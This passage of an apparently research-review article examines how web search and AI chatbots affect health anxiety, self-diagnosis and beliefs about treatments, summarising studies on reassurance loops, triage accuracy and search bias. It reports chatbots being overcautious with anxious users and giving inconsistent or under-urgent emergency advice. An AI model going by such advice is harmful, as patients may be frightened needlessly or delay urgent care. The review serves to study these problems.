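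Baumgartner and Hartmann had people read about an invented bacterial disease with ordinary symptoms such as stomach pain. Health-anxious readers worried more about the disease and thought they were more likely to catch it, but only when the source seemed trustworthy. A chatbot that people trust more could therefore also frighten them more when its answer is alarming.

Both experiments show that alarming text can raise anxiety, but they don't show that ordinary searching does, because the researchers chose the text. Singh and Brown let participants search for themselves in a laboratory, and about 60% escalated at least once from looking up a common symptom to looking up a serious illness. Among highly health-anxious people, anxiety rose after 55.3% of escalations, stayed the same after about 28% and fell after 17%. The proportions were similar among less anxious people, who were less likely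 to escalate. In this study, then, anxious people differed mainly in what they looked up, whereas Baumgartner and Hartmann found that anxious people reacted more strongly to the same text.

In the most direct test of searching itself, an experiment that Schenkel and colleagues cite, researchers had 147 volunteers, nearly all of them students, hyperventilate to cause real symptoms, then randomly assigned each person to google the cause, use a medical app or wait. Both tools left people more anxious about their health than waiting did, and more inclined to see a doctor, with little difference between the tools. This is good evidence that looking up symptoms can cause anxiety, at least for a short time. It also suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a list of links, which makes it more likely to carry over to chatbots. But waiting may have let people stop thinking about their bodies, so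 some of the anxiety could have come from attention to the symptoms rather than from anything they read.

The effect on anxiety also seems to depend on whose symptoms people look up. When 5,000 people in another study searched the web about a written case, their anxiety did not change.

Treatment studies can also test whether searching causes anxiety. Newby and McElroy took an online course of cognitive behavioral therapy for health anxiety and added exercises for cutting down on health searches. Cyberchondria fell much more in the treated group than in a control group that received a different program, and this drop statistically accounted for part of the fall in health anxiety. If searching less reduced people's anxiety, searching was probably helping to sustain it. However, the course also taught other techniques, and people may have searched less because they already felt better.

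There is evidence both that looking up symptoms makes people anxious and that anxious people look them up. The effect of searching on anxiety is clearest within a single session. Over months it is small, and researchers have found it only in people who were not very anxious to begin with.

### Why people keep checking

Even if searching does not make the most anxious people steadily worse, it may keep them from getting better. The usual explanation is a loop of reassurance seeking. For example, a man notices a flutter in his chest and worries that he has heart disease. The fear makes his heart beat faster, which gives him more to notice. He searches, reads that flutters are usually harmless and feels relieved. That relief makes him more likely to search next time. Searching also keeps him from learning that the fear would have passed without it. An hour later he wonders whether the page meant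 flutters like his, and he searches again.

One difficulty with this account is that people keep searching even though many searches make them feel worse. Schenkel and colleagues answer that occasional relief can sustain a habit better than reliable relief. If every search had calmed the man, he would take a few frightening ones in a row as a sign that the method had stopped working. If only one search in four calms him, three bad ones in a row are not unusual, and he has learned that the next one may bring relief, so he has a reason to continue after frightening results.

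Schenkel and colleagues offer this loop as a hypothesis. It fits the finding that even highly anxious people sometimes feel better after a search, but most studies had compared different people rather than following the same person across many searches. It could also explain the panel results, because a loop that takes minutes and keeps anxiety constantly high would be hard to detect in surveys months apart.

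### Are people who ask chatbots more anxious?

The largest study so far finds a link between asking AI about health and anxiety, similar to the one for web search. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes an analysis, led by Yusen Zhai, of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked generative AI tools health questions had 52% greater odds of screening positive for clinically significant anxiety.

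About 52% of the people who asked AI health questions screened positive for anxiety, compared with 43% of those who did not, so a positive screen was about a fifth more common, not 52% more common. Odds make the gap look larger because they divide the number of people who screen positive by the number who don't.

Zhai's team does not claim that AI use causes anxiety. The link remained after they accounted for factors including age, race and ethnicity, sex and socioeconomic status, but the university does not list physical illness among these factors. Illness could explain part of the link, because people with more symptoms have more to ask about and more to worry about. The link with depression was almost as strong (47% against 38%), which suggests something broader than health worries and chatbot use reinforcing each other. The data come from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since replaced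 the chatbots people used then.

Experiments on chatbots and health anxiety are harder to find. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) reviewed 27 studies but focused on outcomes such as use, trust and whether users check the answers, not on anxiety. Five of the studies reported that emotional or interpersonal comfort attracted people to these tools. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* says direct evidence that generative AI causes cyberchondria is "not yet established". For now, predictions about chatbots have to rest on research on web searches, clinicians' observations and a few detailed cases.

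### A source of reassurance that never gets tired

Clinicians have begun to describe the loop in chatbot users. In *Whatever Your Chatbot Is Saying, It Isn't Therapy*, Saini and Bailen (2026), a psychiatrist and a psychologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, write that someone worried about a symptom might ask the same question repeatedly and get a calm, plausible answer each time, which keeps the loop going. They don't say how often this happens.

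Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain why a chatbot might sustain the loop better than a relative. A husband whose wife asks him the same question for the tenth time gets tired, hesitates or refuses to answer. This frustrates her, but it forces her to live with the doubt for a while, and she may discover that nothing terrible happens. Exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) depends on this kind of discovery. A chatbot answers within seconds at any hour, and she can rephrase the question until the answer fits her exact fear.

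Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with this learning. They also expect the effect to depend on the product, since a model that hedges provides less certainty. Chatbots may prolong worries more often than they start them, because they usually respond only when asked. By contrast, people with OCD in *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults* described worries set off by videos and headlines they hadn't looked for. One participant spent hours every day researching diet after seeing a video about a food and liver disease.

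The most detailed record of the loop comes from a single patient. In *Can I Trust My Body?*, Pan, Hui and Prpa (2026) analyzed three years of ChatGPT use by the first author, a researcher in his twenties with panic disorder. He had 43 documented episodes of panic-like symptoms between July 2023 and June 2026 and used ChatGPT in 31 of them. OpenAI changed the underlying models during that time, so the results don't describe any one version.

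In one episode he sent ChatGPT a blood pressure reading and asked whether it was dangerous. ChatGPT replied that one reading did not establish an emergency. When he sent a second reading, it began to ask why he was measuring again. When he wrote that the reading was "finally" 125/79, ChatGPT pointed out that he was waiting for a number that would let him feel safe, and asked him to stop. He then said he had taken more than 30 measurements in half an hour.

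In the blood pressure episode, the first calm answer did not stop the checking, as the loop would predict. But ChatGPT then recognized the pattern, which Zaboski and colleagues fear a chatbot will not reliably do. Such replies were not rare. Of the 636 replies with one clear purpose, 97 mainly tried to interrupt checking, while 114 mainly reassured him. There is no record of whether he stopped checking in this episode, and the counts cover what ChatGPT proposed, not what he did.

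ChatGPT could recognize the pattern because he kept reporting his measurements in one conversation. If he had opened a new chat for each reading, and ChatGPT had no memory of the earlier chats, every question would have looked like the first. Researchers who study conversation logs face the same problem, because some of the many conversations that end after one reply could be repeated checks by the same person in separate chats.

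Full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years, but he was also receiving counseling and medication, so ChatGPT may have contributed little. He classified all the replies himself, and his coauthors did not see the conversations.

### Can a good answer end the worry?

Research on web searches also gives reasons to expect that chatbots will calm people. In the interviews that Schenkel and colleagues review, people stopped searching when they found a harmless explanation or cleared up their uncertainty. They started new searches when what they read was conflicting, confusing or inconclusive. A chatbot can replace ten conflicting pages with one explanation that fits the symptom, and it can answer the follow-up question that would have started another search. Most people, who are not caught in a loop of worrying and searching, may well stop there.

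A reliably calming chatbot would change how often anxious people get relief from looking up symptoms. Relief that comes every time usually builds a habit quickly, and the habit fades quickly once the relief stops, but a chatbot may never stop providing it. The same answer could therefore settle a passing worry in one person and strengthen a compulsion in another.

Pan and colleagues also report that familiar explanations could make sensations less frightening, but advice was hard to use during an attack. In one episode, ChatGPT suggested a breathing exercise, and the patient replied that he could not control his breathing and his heart rate was still rising. ChatGPT then turned to warning signs and, after he reported more symptoms, advised emergency care. He took a sedative his doctors had already prescribed for attacks and did not go to the hospital.

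### When caution is frightening

Advice to seek care just in case may make people anxious. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers train chatbots to err on the side of safety, and that this harms people with anxiety or OCD. Telling someone at very low risk to watch for symptoms gives them a reason to keep checking. Recommending an unnecessary appointment suggests that the danger is real, and can lead to tests that carry risks.

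To illustrate the problem, they put 21 questions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Qwen in August 2025. The developers have since released newer models to replace all three. Two of the paper's authors, who have or have had OCD, based the questions on their own past, present or hypothetical worries. One of them labeled the replies, and a second person labeled a sample of ten to check for agreement. On two of the labels most important to the argument, encouraging symptom checking and reinforcing "what if" thinking, the two raters agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The test also did not measure anyone's anxiety. The argument is plausible, but this test does little to support it.

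There is better evidence that AI tools leave out reassuring facts. Guo and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wong and colleagues that tested Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, an AI search engine. When someone asked about the complications of a medical procedure, at most 5% of the tools' answers mentioned that the complications were rare. An answer that omits this can leave the reader far too worried, even if every statement in it is correct.

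A chatbot can avoid both the excessive caution that Guo and colleagues object to and the excessive certainty that Zaboski and colleagues object to. "It could be your heart, so see a doctor to be safe" is cautious but gives no idea of the risk, while "You're completely fine" expresses a certainty that no chatbot can have. A better answer would give the rough likelihood of a serious cause, list the changes that would call for urgent care, and explain that asking again without such a change won't add anything.

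This only works if the chatbot has judged the risk correctly. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a user's chest pain had been evaluated as benign more than 20 times. Someone with the same pain who has never seen a doctor about it needs a different reply. UT Southwestern, a medical center in Texas, illustrates health anxiety with a young mother who has facial numbness, blurry vision and fatigue. After consulting Google and ChatGPT, she becomes worried about multiple sclerosis, and the worry grows until it disrupts her life. But those symptoms can be signs of the disease, and an answer that only calmed her could delay an examination she needs.

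An experiment could test whether chatbots keep the loop of anxiety and repeated questions going. Researchers could recruit people with a current symptom that a doctor has already checked, including enough people with high health anxiety to study separately. They would randomly assign each person to a chatbot that answers repeated questions as if they were new, or to one that answers each question fully once and then points out when it is repeated. If the loop works as clinicians describe, both chatbots should reduce anxiety within minutes, but people using the first should come back more often over the following days and be more anxious a week later. A study that measured anxiety only at the end of the first conversation would miss that difference and might even make the more harmful chatbot look better.

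## Do people diagnose themselves better with a search engine or a chatbot?

People diagnosed written cases better with their usual sources, mostly a search engine, than with 2024 chatbots. Neither was better for deciding how urgently to seek care. The evidence comes mainly from one large randomized experiment. The three chatbots tested could solve nearly all the cases on their own, but people using them could not, so the main weakness was communication rather than medical knowledge. Companies have since replaced all three models, and later tests suggest that a chatbot does better when it asks the questions.

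### What twelve minutes of searching adds

The largest study of how searching the web affects laypeople's diagnoses is *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021). In April 2019, Levine and Mehrotra gave each of 5,000 US adults one of 48 short written cases and asked them to imagine that it was happening to a close family member. Participants listed the three most likely diagnoses and chose one of four levels of urgency: calling 911 or going to the emergency department, seeing a doctor within a day, seeing one within a week, or letting the problem get better on its own. They then searched the web however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

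| | Before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the three listed | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Correct triage | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| Anxiety, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Searching helped a little with diagnosis and not at all with triage. Without using the internet, 21 primary care doctors diagnosed 95.7% of the cases correctly, so searching closed only about a tenth of the gap between laypeople and doctors. The triage scoring was also lenient. It depended only on whether people chose correctly between care within a day and anything slower, so someone who would have had a relative with a heart attack see a doctor within a day still got credit.

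People were worst at diagnosing the emergencies (40.4% correct before searching, against 67.4% for cases that needed no doctor) but best at triaging them (87.0% against 69.3%). People can tell that someone needs an ambulance without knowing why. Searching did not change triage at any level of severity, and Levine and Mehrotra found no sign that it made people choose more urgent care. If some participants moved to a more frightening explanation, others must have moved the other way.

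The small net gain in diagnosis also combines changes in both directions. After searching, 9.6% of participants went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 5.4% went from right to wrong. These were about 19% of those who started out wrong and about 11% of those who started out right. For triage, 6.2% went from wrong to right and 6.6% from right to wrong, so average accuracy barely changed even though 640 people's answers did.

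Levine and Mehrotra describe the other 85.1% as anchored on their original diagnosis, and suggest that people may search for support for what they already believe. But about half of the participants started with the right diagnosis, and keeping it is not a bias. The 85.1% also seems to include people who swapped one wrong diagnosis for another, because everyone counted as changing made one of the two kinds of change in the previous paragraph. So more people probably changed their minds than the figure suggests.

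The study had no control group that answered twice without searching. Some people would have changed their answers after 12 minutes of thought, so searching may not have caused the whole gain or all the losses. Writing down a first answer may also have made people more reluctant to abandon it. Participants were also diagnosing an imagined relative rather than a real one. They searched for about three times as long as people in an earlier study who were looking up their own symptoms, which suggests that they took the task seriously, but also that they may have searched more patiently than a worried person would.

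Experience of illness made more difference than the search did. After accounting for other characteristics, people in poor health were 16.3 percentage points more likely to diagnose the case correctly than people in excellent health, and women were 9.4 points more likely than men. Education made no clear difference.

Before chatbots, people could use symptom checkers instead of search. These programs ask about symptoms and return a list of possible causes. In a 2015 audit by Semigran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 23 symptom checkers put the correct diagnosis first in only 34% of evaluations, according to *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't show that laypeople beat the programs, because Levine and Mehrotra's participants got credit if any of their three diagnoses was correct. *SymptomAI* also cites a 2021 comparison in which symptom checkers detected emergencies more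 reliably than laypeople but were not consistently more accurate overall. Evidence on the safety of symptom checkers remains thin. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, included only four studies, all of programs that follow fixed rules.

### Three chatbots against people's usual sources

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the randomized experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website,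 usually that of the National Health Service (NHS). AI summaries in search results were still uncommon, so these were mostly traditional searches.

Three doctors wrote ten cases, including gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a person should consider. Each case included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered. Participants then chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant to that choice. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses.

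When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of the cases, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, a gap of about 13 percentage points, though the control group still succeeded less than half the time. The control group was also better at naming the serious conditions that doctors had marked as red flags.

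The chatbot groups and the control group did not differ significantly on triage. Overall, participants chose the right level of care 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They did much worse than Levine and Mehrotra's participants, largely because an answer counted as right only if it matched the exact step on the scale. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

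On their project page, Bean and colleagues go further than these results when they write that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment." The experiment supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing care. It also had no group that relied on judgment alone, because the control group could combine what they knew with what they found. The British setting may have favored the control group, since the cases started from UK clinical guidance, the levels of care mirrored the NHS, and the NHS website is free and written for patients. Ordinary searching might do less well in a country without such a site.

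The 13-point gap is surprisingly large, given that Levine and Mehrotra's participants gained only about 4 points from searching. If the British control group gained about the same, people with no tool at all would have beaten the chatbot users by around 9 points, which would mean the chatbots made people worse at naming conditions. Perhaps people with a chatbot stopped drawing on what they already knew. This is a guess based on two very different studies, and testing it would require a group with no tool.

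### How the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see whether the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition to the participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
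| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the chatbots named the right condition about 95% of the time when given the full case and about 69% of the time when a person described it. People's own answers included it less than 34.5% of the time, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. Command R+ did worst with the full case and best in conversation, although its lead in conversation is small enough to be due to chance.

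The first loss came partly from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the chatbot needed, and the person added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones case did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss.

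The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations the chatbot's first answer was correct, but it added wrong suggestions after the person gave more details. In two others it wrote mainly about a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another it gave a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK. People could sometimes recover from such errors. One participant, working on a case of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), corrected Llama 3's misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion.

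Two people given the subarachnoid hemorrhage case both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but received opposite advice. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that GPT-4o suggested one had a migraine or tension headache and should rest in a dark room and take over-the-counter pain relief, while it told the other to go to the emergency room. Bean told the newspaper that very small changes in wording make very big differences.

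The small difference in wording was medically important here, though, because only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic warning sign of a bleed. The first answer was still dangerous, since a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light needs urgent attention even if it didn't start suddenly. But a doctor who heard the first description would have asked how the headache started. GPT-4o didn't ask, so its advice depended on how the patient described the symptoms.

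The second loss happened when people chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's list. If they had listed every condition the chatbot mentioned, about 69% of their answers would have counted as correct.

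That last figure also shows a weakness in the score. Bean and colleagues asked for the conditions that mattered to the participant's decision, and a sensible person who had read about three possibilities might list only the most convincing one. A low score therefore means that people often found the wrong condition most convincing, though they may have noticed the others. This is a problem of belief as well as memory. People who had used GPT-4o were also more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, despite doing worse on the diagnoses.

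For triage, the models themselves were a bigger part of the problem. Even when given the full case, they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who conveyed every fact and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong more than 40% of the time.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often cite scores on licensing exam questions as evidence that a model is good at medicine. To see whether these scores predicted how well people would do, Bean and colleagues took 236 questions relevant to the conditions in their ten cases from MedQA, a widely used set of exam questions. The models usually scored above the human pass mark of about 60%. But a model's score on a topic was largely unrelated to how well people using it did on that topic. In several cases, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer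 than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. Exam questions already contain the relevant facts, whereas participants had to find those facts and give them to the model.

In a more realistic test, Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient. They gave it the cases and told it to act like someone without medical knowledge, use plain language, keep its messages short and consult each of the three chatbots. In 300 simulated conversations, these patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their choices also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and case, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, whereas real people given the same case and chatbot disagreed with one another.

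The simulation also didn't reliably predict which cases people would find hard. Simulated and human scores were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing care. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten cases per model. Researchers might improve the simulation, for example by basing the artificial patients on what real people leave out. But a developer who had relied on this version would have expected nearly twice as many correct diagnoses as people made.

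### Have newer models closed the gap?

The models in Bean and colleagues' paper were well out of date by the time it appeared in February 2026. *The Patient Is Always Right?*, an October 2026 paper, describes Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the free models of the two most widely used chat assistants, and therefore the ones people are most likely to use for self-diagnosis. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them will also do better.

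In their own results, the old models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could hardly raise that figure. Triage had more room for improvement. The biggest possible gains would come from getting the facts from users and helping them choose between the suggestions, neither of which exam scores measure.

Later tests have mostly covered triage, usually without human users. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with NHS 111 online, the British health service's symptom checker, on ten cases. Each tool made one mistake. NHS 111 recommended a call with a nurse for an acute form of glaucoma that needed the emergency department, and both chatbots were too cautious about a kidney infection. Ten cases are too few to rank the tools, but they show that a chatbot's advice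 can be about as good as a symptom checker's when the chatbot is given all the details of the case.

A larger test found more worrying errors. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI had launched on January 7, 2026. Over three days that month, when the feature ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, they entered 60 written cases in 16 variants each. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of clear emergencies. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of the cases that didn't need one, though it never sent those cases to the emergency department.

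The 52% is based on only four cases about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood). Variants of these cases produced 64 answers, of which 33 were wrong, 28 of them about asthma. In a separate check of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never understated the urgency in 128 answers. It seems to have recognized textbook emergencies but missed some in which the patient was getting worse and did not yet look desperately ill. One answer about asthma noted an early sign of failing breathing, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

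Irrelevant details could also change the response. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants of the case without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results, although the danger was the same. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency changed in 13.3% of answers when the case included someone else's reassurance or alarm, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious, compared with 3.3% when it didn't.

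The format of the test also affects the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and told it to answer even if it would normally ask for more information. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on the same 60 cases: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied how the cases were worded and how the models had to answer. Overall accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%, but results for the same four emergency cases varied widely.

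| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original test | Ordinary text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Ordinary text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The answers behind the 50% were less alarming than the number, even though it looks like a replication of the finding about ChatGPT Health. All of them recommended prompt care. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or a check was impossible. These answers were scored as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". The doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also doubted that the patient in the asthma case had to go to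 the emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the error rate depends on the test's format. That is a fair criticism of the 52%, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe. They did not test that product, and each format produced new answers that could have differed in substance. They also point out that real triage is a conversation. Of all answers in ordinary text, 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report, which a single-message test cannot follow up.

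People might not do their part, however. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study often failed to pass on details they had read in the case, and most conversations in the chatbot logs described earlier ended after one reply. Patients can still act on "go if your ketones are high" without writing back, but only if they remember the whole instruction, have a way to measure their ketones and do so. Testing only what the model writes can't show whether people will do any of these things.

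### Letting the chatbot ask first

A chatbot could ask for important details that people leave out. Sayres and colleagues built Google's Wayfinding AI to do this, and users rated it as more helpful than an unmodified chatbot. The researchers developed it through three rounds of interviews with 33 people who had health questions of their own. In the first round, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before answering over one that answered immediately. One said this version saved them from having to work out how much information to give.

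In the second round, however, the system put its questions inside long answers, and only one person answered them directly. Participants had not noticed the questions or thought they were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues then moved the answer to a separate column, so that the main conversation contained only the questions.

In the final comparison, with 130 people, the Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in its first reply in 88% of the conversations that participants shared, against 8% for the unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with Gemini. But participants showed no clear preference when they had to choose which system they would use for a future question. The layout and the model changed together, so the study can't separate the effect of better questions from the effect of making them easier to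 see.

Breda and colleagues, also at Google, tested whether such questions improve the diagnosis. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people with real symptoms used one of five chatbots in the Fitbit app, chosen at random. One behaved like an ordinary version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced, and let users decide what to mention. Two asked the questions that medical students are taught to ask, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two, adapted from the Wayfinding AI, chose their own questions. All five gave a list of possible diagnoses.

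All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the ordinary one, by 27.57% on average. The two based on medical students' questions included the right diagnosis among their top five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. One version updated its list after every reply and still beat the ordinary chatbot, so users apparently don't have to wait until the end for an answer. The AI's lists were also more accurate than those made by other doctors who read the same conversations, but this comparison somewhat favors the AI because the doctors could not ask their own questions.

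This is strong evidence that interviewing helps, since Breda and colleagues assigned participants to chatbots at random and the symptoms were real. The accuracy figures are less certain. Only 1,228 of the participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis from a health care provider, and the researchers had to trust their reports. Some had lived with a chronic illness for years and may have described it in terms that revealed the diagnosis.

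Other developers may already be moving in this direction. Breda and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no major consumer chatbot made sure to collect more information before suggesting a diagnosis. But in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37% of the ordinary text answers included at least one question for the patient, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. Sayres and colleagues found that a question at the end of an answer is easier to ignore than one that comes before it.

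The Fitbit study had no group that used a search engine, so it does not show that a chatbot now beats one. It also scored the chatbot's list of suggestions without asking users which one they believed. Breda and colleagues contrast their results with the drop to 34.5% in Bean and colleagues' experiment, but that figure describes the participants' own answers. The closer comparison is with the 69% of conversations in which the older chatbots mentioned a relevant condition, and most of that advantage disappeared when people had to choose. Bean and colleagues' participants chose poorly from about two suggestions, and the Fitbit users had up to five.

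## How did search results change what people believed about treatments and vaccines?

Questions about treatments, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag, are easier to study than questions about symptoms because many of them have a known answer. Researchers usually take the correct answer from Cochrane Reviews, which combine the clinical evidence on a treatment, and check whether searching brings people closer to it. In some experiments, search results changed people's answers a great deal, making them more or less accurate depending on what the results contained. What people read depended on which pages existed, how the search engine ranked them and what words people typed. A chatbot doesn't show users a ranked list, but the available pages and the user's wording can still affect its answer.

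### Why a search usually finds that a treatment works

In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), Ryen White studied yes-or-no health questions, using doctors' consensus answers as the standard for correctness. The search results strongly favored one answer, usually yes, whether or not yes was correct. Searchers also preferred positive information, by more than the share of questions whose correct answer was yes would justify.

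*Content Bias in Online Health Search* (White and Hassan, 2014) found that the imbalance toward pages reporting that treatments help began before ranking, in the pages the search engine had indexed. Certain ranking signals and query terms then added to it. *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) cites White and Hassan's figures for a major search engine. On average, 80.69% of the top ten results for a treatment reported that it helped, 12.29% were inconclusive and 7.01% reported that it didn't help.

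Many treatments that people look up do work, so a high share of positive results is not necessarily an error. But pages that call a treatment unhelpful seem to be hard to find. When Pogacar and colleagues collected pages from Bing, Yahoo and Google for an experiment, they struggled to find eight such pages for some of the treatments, and filled the gaps with pages about side effects or possible harm. People who sell a remedy have a reason to write about it, but few people have a reason to publish a page saying, for example, that cinnamon doesn't help with diabetes.

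### What a page of wrong results does

Pogacar and colleagues asked 60 students about ten treatments, five that work and five that don't. Each student answered two of the questions without search results. For the other eight, the student saw a page of ten results, either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse. Students could open the results but not search for more, and then chose "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive".

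Students were right 43% of the time without search results, 65% with mostly correct results and 23% with mostly incorrect ones. The share who chose the opposite of the truth rose from 20% without results to about 38% with mostly incorrect results. Across all the results pages, students were right 44% of the time, almost the same as without results, because the gains from mostly correct pages and the losses from mostly incorrect ones canceled out.

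Averaging the figures for the individual treatments shows that wrong results did the most damage when the treatment didn't work:

| Share of correct answers | No results | Mostly incorrect results | Mostly correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments that work | 48% | 37% | 73% |
| Treatments that don't work | 38% | 10% | 56% |

If about four in five real results are positive, a search about an effective treatment resembles the last column, and a search about an ineffective one resembles the middle column. Ordinary searching would then raise accuracy from 48% to 73% for effective treatments and lower it from 38% to 10% for ineffective ones. In the most extreme case, cinnamon for diabetes, six of the 12 students who saw no results correctly answered that it doesn't help, but none of the 24 who saw mostly incorrect results did.

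The real loss is probably smaller. The four-in-five figure is an average over all treatments, and the share of positive results may be lower for ineffective ones. Many of the students' mistakes were also cautious. In the 240 decisions about ineffective treatments that followed a results page, students chose "inconclusive" 97 times and "helps" 64 times.

Knowledge of the treatment gave some protection against incorrect results. When the search results were mostly incorrect, students who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But even they did no better than students who had seen no results.

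### Why other experiments found smaller changes

In *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, White found that searching changed people's beliefs about yes-or-no medical questions only slightly, and tended to move them toward yes. Beliefs shifted more when White filled the results mostly with one answer and ranked it above the other. Pogacar and colleagues report that when White's results favored the correct answer in this way, accuracy reached 74.9% on questions whose correct answer was yes, but only 63.1% on questions whose correct answer was no.

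In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Horvitz measured people's beliefs about treatments before, during and after a search. People's initial beliefs still influenced their final ones, and the study found evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what you already believe.

Pogacar and colleagues probably found larger effects for two reasons. First, they deliberately did not ask students what they believed beforehand, as White and Horvitz had done, because someone who has stated a belief has to admit a mistake to change it. Second, White and Horvitz used either real results or an even mix of answers, which gives people less reason to change their minds than a page with eight wrong results. A chatbot usually gives one answer rather than an even mix, so the effects of the lopsided pages may better predict its influence.

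### How much does the order of results matter?

The evidence that the ranking of search results changes beliefs is weaker than the evidence that their content does. Pogacar and colleagues varied whether the highest correct result came first or third. When most results were correct, participants' accuracy was 70% with a correct result first and 59% with the first two wrong. When most results were incorrect, accuracy was 23% in both cases. The effect of rank was not statistically significant, but the study was a mild test because it changed only the top of the page.

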